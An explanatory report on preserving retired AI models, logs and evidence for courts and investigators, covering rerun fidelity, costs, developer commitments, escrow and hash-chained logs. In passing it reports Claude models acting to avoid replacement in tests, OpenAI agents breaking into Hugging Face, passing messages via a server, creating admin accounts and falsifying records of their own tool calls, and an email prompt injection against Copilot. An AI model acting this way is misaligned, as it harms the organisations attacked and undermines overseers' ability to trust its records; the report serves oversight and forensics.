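If a judge orders a developer to keep a sealed copy of a model and the developer keeps the weights and little else, the parties may find years later that the copy won't run or no longer behaves as it did. This matters most for claims about causes, because investigators usually need a working model to test them.

### Four levels of preservation

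| Level | What exists | Who can run the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The weight files, on the developer's systems | Nobody, until engineers rebuild the software | The rebuilt system may behave differently |
| Complete archive | The weights and everything needed to run them | The developer's staff | Outsiders have to trust the developer's account of any test |
| Research access | A running copy on the developer's or a third party's computers | Approved researchers | Whoever approves researchers can refuse or withdraw access |
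| Public release | Weights that anyone can download | Anyone with enough hardware | The app's system prompt, filters and tools are often missing |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has stored only a model's weights or a complete archive, since in both cases they have only the developer's statement that it has kept the model. A lawyer or regulator should ask when someone last loaded the copy and ran it.

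Publicly releasing a model gives the most people access, but it may reproduce the original system less well than a complete archive would. On the social network X, for example, Grok could draw on users' recent posts when answering. People who download a Grok model's published weights don't get those posts, so they can study the model but can't recreate what X users saw.

### What a faithful rerun needs

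A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The inference code then uses the weights to calculate which token is likely to come next. The tokenizer and inference code have to match the weights exactly, and the rest of the system has to match what users had at the time.

| Part | What happens if it is missing or different |
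|---|---|
| Tokenizer | With the wrong numbering, the output is gibberish |
| Inference code and model configuration | The model won't load, or runs with errors that are hard to notice |
| Numerical precision | Many individual answers change, even if the average score barely does |
| Conversation format (the markers that separate the system prompt from the user's words) | The model may ignore instructions or continue the user's message |
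| Sampling settings | Answers vary more or less than they did, so rates shift |
| System prompt | Tone, refusals and advice can all change |
| Filters | The test shows answers that the app would have blocked |
| Tools and the data they return | The model can't act, or acts on different information |
| Routing rules | Investigators may test a model that the user never reached |

When a retired model is run again, obvious failures such as gibberish are the least dangerous because nobody would mistake them for the original model's answers. A copy run without the app's filters looks normal but may seem far more harmful than the app was.

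Numerical precision is the number of bytes used to store each weight. Developers often run models at reduced precision to save memory. Singh found with compressed models that two versions with nearly the same overall score can disagree on many individual questions. An investigator who restores a model at the wrong precision could therefore get a different answer to the question in dispute.

Even a complete archive may not reproduce an answer word for word. Computers round the result of each calculation, so different chips, which may add the same numbers in a different order, can produce slightly different totals. That difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Investigators should therefore compare how often a behaviour occurs before and after restoration.

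To make it possible to check that a restored model behaves like the original, the developer can run a fixed list of prompts a few hundred times each before retirement and store the answers with the weights. Anyone who restores the model can then run the list again and check whether the new answers differ from the stored ones by more than chance would explain. Answers that outsiders saved while the model was in service are an even better reference, because the developer didn't choose them.

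Tools are harder to preserve. One OpenAI tool, which ran commands on a customer's computer, worked only with the model `codex-mini-latest`. OpenAI ended support for the tool when it removed the model in February 2026, so anyone restoring the model would have to restore the tool too. Web search can't be restored, because the web has changed. Investigators can give the model the search results recorded in an old transcript, but only until it searches for something it didn't look up the first time.

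OpenAI disables customers' fine-tuned versions of a model when it withdraws the base model, and on 23 October 2026 it removed fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A business whose fine-tuned GPT-4 chatbot harmed someone may still have the training examples, but it never had the resulting weights, and preserving the standard GPT-4 would not preserve them.

Engineers can package a model with its software so that it depends on little else, but the chips that software was written for will eventually wear out or leave the data centre. New chips may need new software, which can introduce errors. If nobody tests an archive for ten years, the weights may survive but the model may no longer run, so the developer should restore the model from time to time and run the reference prompts.

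### What storage and serving cost

Storing a model takes little space by the standards of a large company. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2.1 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

Grok 2.5 provides a rough check on this method. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reports that it has 268 billion parameters, so its weights should take up about 536 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Zuo reports a size of roughly 500 gigabytes in *xAI Releases Grok 2.5 Open Source Model with 500 GB Weights*.

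Running the larger model is much more expensive, because the weights must be loaded into the memory of specialised chips. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the weights alone need 27 chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the developer would need four servers, or 32 chips. The table assumes a storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Actual prices vary, and large developers own many of their chips.

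| What the money buys | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One stored copy for a year | 2,100 GB × $0.02 × 12 months | About $500 |
| Three stored copies for a year | 3 × $504 | About $1,500 |
| One running copy for a day | 32 chips × $2 × 24 hours | About $1,500 |
| One running copy for a year | 32 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours | About $560,000 |

Keeping the model running all year costs over a thousand times as much as storing it. Each additional model needs its own chips, even if hardly anyone uses it. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. Anthropic retired seven more models between January and the end of November 2026. If all seven were as large as the example model, running one copy of each would cost about $3.9 million a year. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, so the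 real figure could be very different.

Keeping a retired model runnable also takes engineers' time. They have to keep old models working every time they change the software that serves the new ones, or maintain a second system. Their time may matter more to a developer than the chips, since the same engineers could be working on products that bring in money.

But investigators rarely need a model all year. The 12,000-call study described earlier would take under two hours with 20 calls running at once, so a developer could load the model for one day, run the study and shut it down. The chips would cost about $1,500, and staff would also have to prepare the system, which could take weeks the first time. Cost is a good reason to close a model to the public but a much weaker reason to refuse an occasional test.

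### Anthropic's commitment and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise of any large developer. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step", and the arithmetic above supports that description.

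Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise. Users become attached to particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly to avoid replacement, and Anthropic hopes that a gentler retirement process will make this less likely. It also thinks that models might have interests of their own, which it describes as the most speculative reason. Anthropic did not list helping investigators or courts as a reason, which may explain some of the gaps in the promise.

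When Anthropic withdraws a model, it also writes a report on the model's deployment and interviews the model about its development, its use and any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic keeps the transcripts and its analysis with the weights, but it doesn't promise to act on the preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then adopted a standard procedure and published guidance for such users.

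The interviews are poor evidence of how a model behaved while it was deployed. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. The deployment report could be more useful to an investigator, particularly if it describes faults that staff found after release. Anthropic has promised to preserve these reports but has not promised to publish them, so someone suing the company should ask for the relevant one by name.

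Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app and, on request, to API customers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company said it intended to approve requests liberally. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months, after the model said in its interview that it would like to keep sharing its thoughts. Anthropic reviews the essays but doesn't edit them.

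API access is by far the most valuable part for researchers. Someone who published a finding about Opus 3 in 2024 can request access to repeat the experiment, and a critic can request access to check it. The app is less suitable because Anthropic hasn't said whether it kept the system prompt and filters that Opus 3 users had in 2024, so a chat in the app today may combine the old model with different ones.

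Anthropic said it chose Opus 3 for its unusual character and popularity, and it did not promise to do the same for other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes Opus 3 as an exception to Anthropic's usual practice of keeping the weights internally and ending public access. The seven models retired since then include Claude Opus 4, whose self-preserving behaviour in tests Anthropic cited when it made its commitment. Outside researchers who want to study that behaviour appear to have no general way to apply for access. In early December, Anthropic still said only that it hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

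Claude Opus 4.5 is the next model to be retired, on 22 January 2027. Researchers who have published findings about the model could ask Anthropic before then whether the company will accept requests for access after retirement.

### What the commitment leaves out

Anthropic promised to keep model weights but did not mention the system prompts, tools, routing rules or inference code that a faithful rerun also needs. Some of the filters that screen for harmful messages are themselves models with their own weights, and customers never use them directly. The promise might cover them as models in "significant internal use", but Anthropic hasn't defined that phrase. If it discarded an old filter, nobody could later test why a harmful message got past it.

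The commitment gives outsiders no right to use the stored models or check that they are intact. Anthropic could make later checks easier by publishing a hash of each model's weights while the model is still in service. The hash would not prove that the stored copy was the model customers had been using, so an auditor would still need to compare the copy's answers with outputs saved while the model was in service.

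Anthropic's promise to keep its old weights lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its weights would be among its most valuable assets, and whoever bought them might have no duty to keep the old ones. A sale of the company could raise the same problem. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk said in May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. If xAI had made a promise like Anthropic's, that promise could have expired within months. Anthropic could close this gap by naming an institution to take the weights if it fails or is sold.

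Anthropic can also change the commitment. The wording was unchanged as of October 2026, but Anthropic has weakened a related promise before. It used to guarantee at least six months' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and now guarantees 60 days. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but that would not restore deleted weights.

### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do

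None of the other four large developers appears to have made a comparable public promise. They may well keep their old weights anyway, since storage is cheap and the models cost a great deal to train. OpenAI says it kept an encrypted copy of the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But outsiders can't rely on companies doing this, because a company that has promised nothing can delete a model without telling anyone, unless it expects litigation.

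| Developer | Public promise to keep retired weights | Access after retirement | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime | Opus 3 only | None of the Claude models |
| OpenAI | None apparent | Paid dedicated capacity in some cases | GPT-2, Whisper and the gpt-oss models, but not GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o |
| Google | None apparent | No general route; some requests go to newer models | Gemma, a separate family, but not Gemini |
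| Meta | None apparent | Not needed for published models | The Llama models, but not every later model |
| xAI | None apparent | Requests go to newer models | Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 |

Publishing some weights doesn't necessarily preserve the models people used. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were trained on text with a focus on science, maths and coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. They can't stand in for GPT-4o in a dispute over what ChatGPT told a teenager. Similarly, Google's Gemma models can't stand in for Gemini.

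OpenAI is due to withdraw `whisper-1`, its speech-to-text model, from its API on 26 February 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). But OpenAI published Whisper's weights years ago, so after the shutdown researchers can still test how often it invents sentences in medical recordings.

xAI has come closest to a practice of releasing older flagship models. It published Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, notes that Musk described Grok 2.5 as xAI's best model of the previous year. In February 2026 he replied "Yes" when someone on X asked whether xAI would release Grok 3, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). No release appears to have followed by early December, although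 xAI stopped offering Grok 3 through its API in May. Researchers who waited for the weights instead of recording the model's answers now have neither.

Published weights can also come with licence conditions. Beebom describes the Grok 2.5 licence as non-commercial, and an engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle said it contained anti-competitive terms. A university researcher can probably work within such a licence, but a paid auditor should read it before using the weights.

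Anthropic has published no Claude weights, and in July 2026 it was the only major AI lab that had not signed an open letter on open weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Signing the letter did not commit the other companies to releasing their own retired models. An investigator who needs an old closed model is more likely to find that it still exists at Anthropic, even though Anthropic publishes the least.

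### Proposals for archives and research access

The best-known proposals come from a 2024 paper by Johnson and Obradovich. They suggest that developers run old models on request and charge the users who ask. They want assurances that developers won't be penalised for giving access to outdated models, presumably because an old model may have faults that the developer has since fixed. They also suggest that a public body or other third party could host many developers' retired models and spread the cost, or that developers could publish the weights. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on the personal website vale.rocks, describes and criticises the paper.

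The essay describes these ideas as reasonable but unrealistic. Companies have little incentive to help people find faults in their old products, and they could refuse access to a journalist working on an exposé. A third-party host might never attract enough paying users. Charging for access would also restrict the history of AI to people who can afford it.

The cost figures above weaken the last two objections. A host that loads models only on request doesn't need many users, and a funded research group could afford about $1,500 for a day's running, though a freelance journalist probably couldn't. The objection about incentives is stronger. If a developer can choose who tests its retired models, it is most likely to turn away the people with the most damaging questions.

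Building a similar model is no substitute for keeping the original. The essay mentions GPT-Neo, an attempt by the research group EleutherAI to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. Such a model can help researchers understand how models of that kind work, but it can't show what GPT-3 would have output.

Libraries have long experience of keeping digital files usable. A librarian writing in Inside Higher Ed recommends starting with their standard methods, which include regularly checking that files haven't changed, keeping copies in several places and using open file formats. Regular checks and open formats would suit closed models well. Keeping copies in several places is harder, because each additional copy could be stolen.

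Escrow could preserve a retired model without leaving the developer in sole control of it. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes pay a neutral agent to hold the source code and release it if the supplier fails. A developer could similarly deposit an encrypted archive of each retired model and divide the key into three parts, held by the developer, the agent and a court or regulator. If any two parts could open the archive, no holder could use the model alone, and the developer could not block a test that the other two had approved. The agreement would have to list the grounds for opening the archive, such as a court order, a regulator's inquiry or the developer's bankruptcy. The agent should also run the reference prompts before accepting the deposit, to check that the copy is complete.

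Nobody appears to have set up such an arrangement for a leading closed model. A public register would be a much easier start. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, 2021) proposes something similar for withdrawn datasets, with a report on each withdrawal, a permanent identifier and a central place to look up the reports. An entry for a retired model could give the snapshot's name, its dates of service, the hash of its weights, who holds a copy and how to request a test. Publishing these details would not help a competitor or an attacker.

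### Security, misuse and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to guard a model's weights, because a leak can't be undone. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Running a copy on a secure server is safer, since researchers can send it prompts without receiving the weights.

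Even then, someone could copy much of the model's ability by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes industrial-scale campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts, and warns that the resulting models lack equally strong safeguards. By the company's own early estimate, new defences have cut the data that such campaigns collect by 90 to 99%.

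The risk of copying is a serious objection to reopening a powerful model to everyone, but a weak objection to giving approved researchers access. A host can check who the researchers are and limit the number of calls, and a study of 12,000 calls is much smaller than an industrial copying campaign. Attackers would also usually prefer to copy the newest model available.

The risk of misuse from publishing a retired model's weights depends on the model. An old chatbot adds little danger if people can already download more capable models, but a recent model with strong hacking abilities could do harm for years. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control how the model is used, because anyone who has them can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers should therefore wait to publish a model's weights until its abilities are commonplace, which may never happen for some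 models.

A retired model may share its design with the developer's current products, so competitors could learn trade secrets from its weights. This risk shrinks as designs change, and it barely applies to researchers who see only the model's answers. It is a reason against giving a third party the complete archive, because the inference code and system prompts may reveal more than the answers would.

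Safety and accuracy conflict most directly over filters. A host that reopens an old model will want to add modern filters. If the question is whether the original system gave dangerous advice, those filters would make the test useless. Investigators then need to run the model with its old filters or none, which calls for a small group of approved people, a secure server and a written record of every prompt.

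## Preserving logs that exist only on the developer's servers

Investigators can restore a model to study how a system tends to behave, but they usually need the developer's logs to find out why a filter passed a particular message. Outsiders can't copy those logs, so whether they survive depends on what the developer's staff do in the first hours after an incident or in the weeks before a model is retired.

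### What the developer should do

The developer should first suspend automatic deletion on every system that might hold relevant records, including backups and contractors' systems. After an incident, it is safer to preserve too much and narrow the selection later. Before a planned retirement, staff have time to choose what to preserve. They should keep the history of system prompts, filters and routing; the safety tests; the complaint files; and a sample of ordinary conversations.

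Staff should be able to place a hold on logs without first deciding how serious an incident is. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to unusual scanning of its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using a software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Stopping a test is disruptive, so it requires a judgement about risk, but copying the logs that day would have been much easier to justify.

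A hold can preserve only logs that still exist. OpenAI's timeline begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the server, and shows them using it to reach the internet on 26 May. If OpenAI had kept these logs for only 30 days, a hold imposed on 20 July, when it connected its agents with the attack, would have preserved logs only from 20 June onward, after both events.

Staff should then copy the records that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks an AI system's records by how quickly they disappear, and the table adapts that ranking.

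| Record, shortest-lived first | How it disappears | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in the chips' memory | The next request overwrites them | Rarely possible without tools installed beforehand |
| The full text given to the model, including retrieved documents | The request ends | Log it as the system assembles it |
| Tool calls and replies in transit | The exchange ends | Record the network traffic |
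| The server's working memory | The server restarts | Copy it before any restart |
| Logs of requests, replies and routing | Scheduled deletion | Suspend deletion |
| Document collections that the model searches | Someone edits or re-indexes them | Make a dated copy |
| Agents' saved actions and memory | The agent continues or its environment resets | Make a dated copy |
| Weights | The developer deletes them after retirement | Keep a sealed copy and its hash |
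| Training data and records of training | The developer deletes or loses track of them | Keep the data or a detailed inventory |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the shortest-lived records within reach first, even if others would be more informative. They present their method as a starting point that nobody has yet tested across real investigations. Their ranking of records won't fit every case. For example, it places agents' saved actions below ordinary logs, but resets destroyed parts of the OpenAI agents' transcripts while the tests were still running.

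Emergency repairs can also destroy evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They also reinstalled the software on compromised machines, and OpenAI doesn't mention copying those machines first. They did preserve files that agents had stored with an outside service before removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

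It is less clear what happened to the agents' earlier message board. OpenAI says that on 5 July it took the compromised server offline and preserved its storage, but Wijk and colleagues were told that replacing the server had erased everything on the board. Future investigators should ask whether the preserved storage still exists and whether it includes the June messages.

Each log entry needs a time in a single time zone and a sequence number, because clocks on different computers can disagree. The OpenAI transcripts lacked such times for individual actions. Each entry should also identify the exact model, system prompt, filters and tools in use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped link between each output and the versions that produced it. A developer could create one by digitally signing the version details when it sends a reply. The signature wouldn't prove that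 the details were correct, but the developer couldn't change them later without detection.

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators need more than the model's final output. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that public accounts omit the details that would show why the assistant complied. Investigators would need the email as the system processed it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and a record of changes to the defences.

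Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. They also recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping agent's basket. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's level of autonomy, as designed and at each stage of the incident. This could help investigators tell whether an agent that bought something without asking broke a rule or whether its user had switched off the request for approval.

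Neither the staff whose work is under investigation nor the AI systems involved should be able to change the preserved copy. On 19 July OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens for the cloud service that stored the company's passwords and keys. If OpenAI had kept an encrypted archive in the same cloud account, with its key in that service, the agents might have been able to open it. The copy therefore needs its own account, logins and keys, and the logging system should be able to add records but not alter them. Opening the archive should require two people, including one from outside the team involved.

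Once staff have made a copy, they can remove dangerous material from the live system. Also on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access.

Whenever staff transfer the copy, they should record the sender, the recipient, the time, the reason and the file's hash. The recipient should recompute the hash on arrival. Anyone who converts the logs to a more convenient format should keep the original and the conversion program, because the converted file will have a different hash.

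OpenAI's plan for future incidents sets out when staff must escalate a problem, which teams respond, and who can pause or isolate a system, but it doesn't include a procedure for preserving evidence. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying behaviour, and the same alert could automatically copy the logs. Such alerts are unlikely to be rare, since METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

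### How a chained log reveals changes

Even in a separate archive, someone at the company can usually alter the records. A chained log lets outsiders detect such changes without having to read the log every day. It works as follows:

1. The recorder writes each event in a fixed format. Even listing the same details in a different order would change the hash.
2. It joins the new entry to the previous entry's hash and computes a hash of the two together. The first entry uses an agreed starting value.
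3. It stores the result beside the entry.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider, who records when they arrived.

Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about mixing medicines, and the log has five entries. The table uses invented four-character codes because a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash after someone changes entry 3 |
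|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks about two medicines | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Router chooses the smaller model | 7e09 | 7e09 |
| 3 | Filter gives the reply a danger score of 0.91 and allows it | c3d8 | 5b70 |
| 4 | App displays the reply | 18fb | e2a4 |
| 5 | User reports the reply | 92e6 | 0d3f |

That evening the developer sends `92e6` to an auditor. A month later, an employee changes the score in entry 3 to 0.19, so that the filter seems to have had no reason to block the reply. If the employee changes nothing else, anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 3 will get `5b70` instead of the stored `c3d8`. If the employee also replaces `c3d8` with `5b70`, entry 4 no longer matches its hash, `18fb`, because the recorder used `c3d8` to calculate it.

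The employee could recalculate entries 4 and 5 as well. The log would then be internally consistent, but its last hash would be `0d3f`, while the auditor has `92e6`. With a real hash function, the employee could not practically make an altered log that still ends in the original hash.

The auditor can now show that the log has changed since that evening, but not which entry changed. If the developer had sent a hash after every entry, the auditor could see that the first two hashes still matched and the third did not. Nobody could recover the original score of 0.91 without another copy of the log.

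In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a system of this kind on 10,000 simulated agent actions. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but missed the one at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. It also failed to detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent versions of a log and shows them to different people. The full system, which records hashes on a public blockchain (a ledger copied across many computers), detected every attack. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works.

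The system also groups entries into batches. It hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash represents the whole batch. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 1,000, the developer needs to reveal only that entry and about ten hashes, so a court could check one conversation without seeing anyone else's.

Anyone who controls the system can rewrite whatever it has logged since the last deposit, so frequent deposits are safer. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, 1,000 deposits on a low-cost blockchain cost about $2.30, so one deposit a minute would cost about $1,200 a year, however many entries the log contained. Recording each action took about 48 microseconds, which users would not notice.

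Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain because the parties to a dispute may not have agreed beforehand on an outsider they both trust. But they didn't test their system against the alternatives, and they accept that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed on one. For a chatbot developer in the European Union, the qualified timestamp described earlier is probably enough. Whichever method the developer chooses, somebody outside the company has to hold the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a log stays under the operator's control, others still have to trust the operator.

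### What a chained log cannot show

A chained log protects whatever the recorder wrote, including errors. If a fault had recorded the danger score as 0.19 from the start, the chain would have preserved the wrong score. An intruder who takes over the recorder can also add false entries with valid hashes. Some OpenAI agents falsified records of their own tool calls as they made them, and chaining the transcripts would not have exposed the falsification.

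The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. If an app sends some requests by a route the recorder doesn't cover, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. A cross-check like the one the investigators used at OpenAI can find such gaps. For example, a customer's bill may show more calls than the developer's log. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is using. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but their prototype doesn't include such hardware.

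If the developer deletes a log and nobody has another copy, the deposited hash proves only that the log once existed. The developer could also delay a deposit while it alters the day's entries, so someone has to watch for late deposits. It could even deposit hashes of two versions in different places and later choose the more flattering version. To prevent this, it should announce in advance where it will deposit its hashes, and everyone should treat the earliest deposit for each period as the valid one.

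Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's chain of thought, partly because reasoning text can contain trade secrets and private information. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it because it can show what an agent misunderstood or planned. A developer can address both concerns by putting a hash of the reasoning in the log's hash chain and storing the text under seal. Reasoning text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but without it Wijk and colleagues would have had much less evidence of why the agents attacked.

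### Who should hold the copy

The table compares five possible holders of the logs themselves.

| Holder | Who can open the records | What triggers it | Who pays | If the developer fails or is sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's separate store | Named legal and security staff | The company's decision, a court order or a regulator's demand | Developer | A buyer or liquidator takes control and may stop paying for storage |
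| Auditor | The audit team, within its contract | A scheduled audit or an incident named in the contract | Usually the developer | The copy survives unless the contract requires its return or deletion |
| Regulator | Authorised officials | An investigation under its legal powers | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | The copy survives |
| Escrow agent | Whoever meets the agreed conditions | A court order, bankruptcy or another listed event | Usually the developer | The copy survives while someone pays the fees |
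| Public archive | Anyone, perhaps after a delay | None, or the end of the delay | The archive's funders or the depositor | The copy survives |

Keeping the logs on the developer's own servers costs the least and exposes them to the fewest people. This is adequate for routine faults, but not when the company is accused of wrongdoing, because the company controls access to the evidence. Chaining and outside deposits reduce this problem by preventing the developer from altering the records unnoticed, but it could still refuse to open them.

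An auditor is more independent than the developer and may understand the records better than anyone else outside the company, but the developer usually pays the auditor and can choose another one next year. The auditor's contract or the law may also prevent it from keeping copies, as Illinois's law allows. A regulator can compel a company to cooperate and doesn't depend on its fees, but a government store of private conversations would be a serious threat to privacy and an obvious target for hackers.

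An escrow agent should regularly check that the files are intact and that the keys still work, but it doesn't need to understand the files. Public archives are a good place for the daily hashes, lists of model versions, and redacted reports, but not for people's conversations.

For serious incidents, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to keep one encrypted copy of the logs and an escrow agent another, while a public archive holds the hashes. The developer and escrow agent could split the key with a court or regulator, as suggested earlier for model weights. This costs more than a single store, and the logs would take longer to open, but the developer could not destroy them by deleting its own copy.

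The agreement also has to remain in force if the company fails. A liquidator has to raise money for creditors, and can raise it from old logs only by selling the conversations in them. The developer should therefore pay for the whole storage period in advance. The agreement should bind any buyer of the company, forbid the sale of the sealed records, and name a regulator to receive them if the escrow agent closes.

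### How long to keep the logs

Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem with cockpit voice recorders, which automatically record over their oldest audio. In February 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule extending the minimum recording time on newly built aircraft from two hours to 25, after several investigations in which the relevant recording had been overwritten. According to AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft*, the longer recorders cost at most about $5,209 more per aircraft. Smaller aircraft have until 2027 or 2029 to comply, depending on their weight.

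Even with a longer loop, someone has to stop the recorder. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, reports that the loss of the audio from Alaska Airlines flight 1282 prompted the FAA to issue a safety alert about preserving recordings in July 2026. A panel had blown out of that aircraft in January 2024.

Harm from an AI system may go undiscovered for months, so a developer should set its log retention period by how long such harm usually takes to come to light. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. They would also keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. Extending retention selectively is better than keeping everyone's conversations for years. Zero data retention may leave no log to extend,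 so Ezell and colleagues also suggest strict limits on which customers qualify.

US drug manufacturers generally have to keep samples from each batch of medicine until a year after its expiry date, so the storage period depends on when people should have stopped using the medicine. For planned retirements, an AI developer could similarly keep each model's system prompts, filter versions and a sample of its logs for a fixed number of years after the model is retired. The developer would then not delete a long-lived model's early records while people were still using the model.

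### Protecting the people in the logs

A developer can preserve evidence of how often a system failed by keeping a sample of its conversations. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, averaging ten kilobytes each, and the developer keeps a random 1% for five years. The sample would grow to about 18 terabytes, which would cost roughly $365 a month to store at the 2 cents per gigabyte assumed earlier. A fault that affected one conversation in a million would appear in the sample about once a day. After a year, investigators could estimate its rate to within about 10% of the true figure.

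The sample would have only a 1% chance of containing any particular user's conversation, so it can't replace a hold on the records of a known incident. The developer also shouldn't be able to influence which conversations it keeps, so it could lodge the day's hash and then select the sample using an unpredictable number published afterwards.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation has replaced names with codes or combined individuals' data. But heavy redaction can ruin the evidence, as it did with the first version of the 20-million-conversation sample in the *New York Times* case. The developer should therefore keep the sealed originals, let most investigators work from a redacted copy, and allow a smaller group to check disputed passages against the originals.

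Summaries and charts can also expose sealed records. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, from releasing cockpit audio, but the board does publish written transcripts. Skores (2026) reports in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, says the ban protects privacy, the integrity of investigations, and victims and their families. In May 2026 the board published an image showing the sound frequencies recorded aboard UPS flight 2976, which had crashed in Louisville. Members of the public used the image to reconstruct audio of the pilots' last moments.

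Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that a man who said he knew nothing about audio took about ten minutes to reconstruct cockpit audio from the National Transportation Safety Board's public files with AI tools. The board temporarily closed public access to the files on all its investigations, and the files on 41 of them were still under review at the end of May. AI developers face a similar risk with their systems' search indexes, which store documents as lists of numbers from which much of the original text may be recoverable. Developers should seal these indexes along with the conversations.

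Encryption can limit what each investigator sees. In Agent Flight Recorder, every entry has its own key, so an auditor examining three actions out of a thousand can receive only the keys to those three. But the developer derives all the entry keys in a batch from a single batch key, so a court that obtained it could open every entry in the batch. Smaller batches would expose fewer unrelated people.

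Separate encryption also lets the developer delete someone's text without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only a hash of the text. The developer destroys the text and the keys that could open any remaining copies, and leaves the hash in place. Since the batch key can recreate every key in the batch, the developer also has to replace that key and re-encrypt the entries it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, because the remaining details, such as times and account numbers, may still identify the person.
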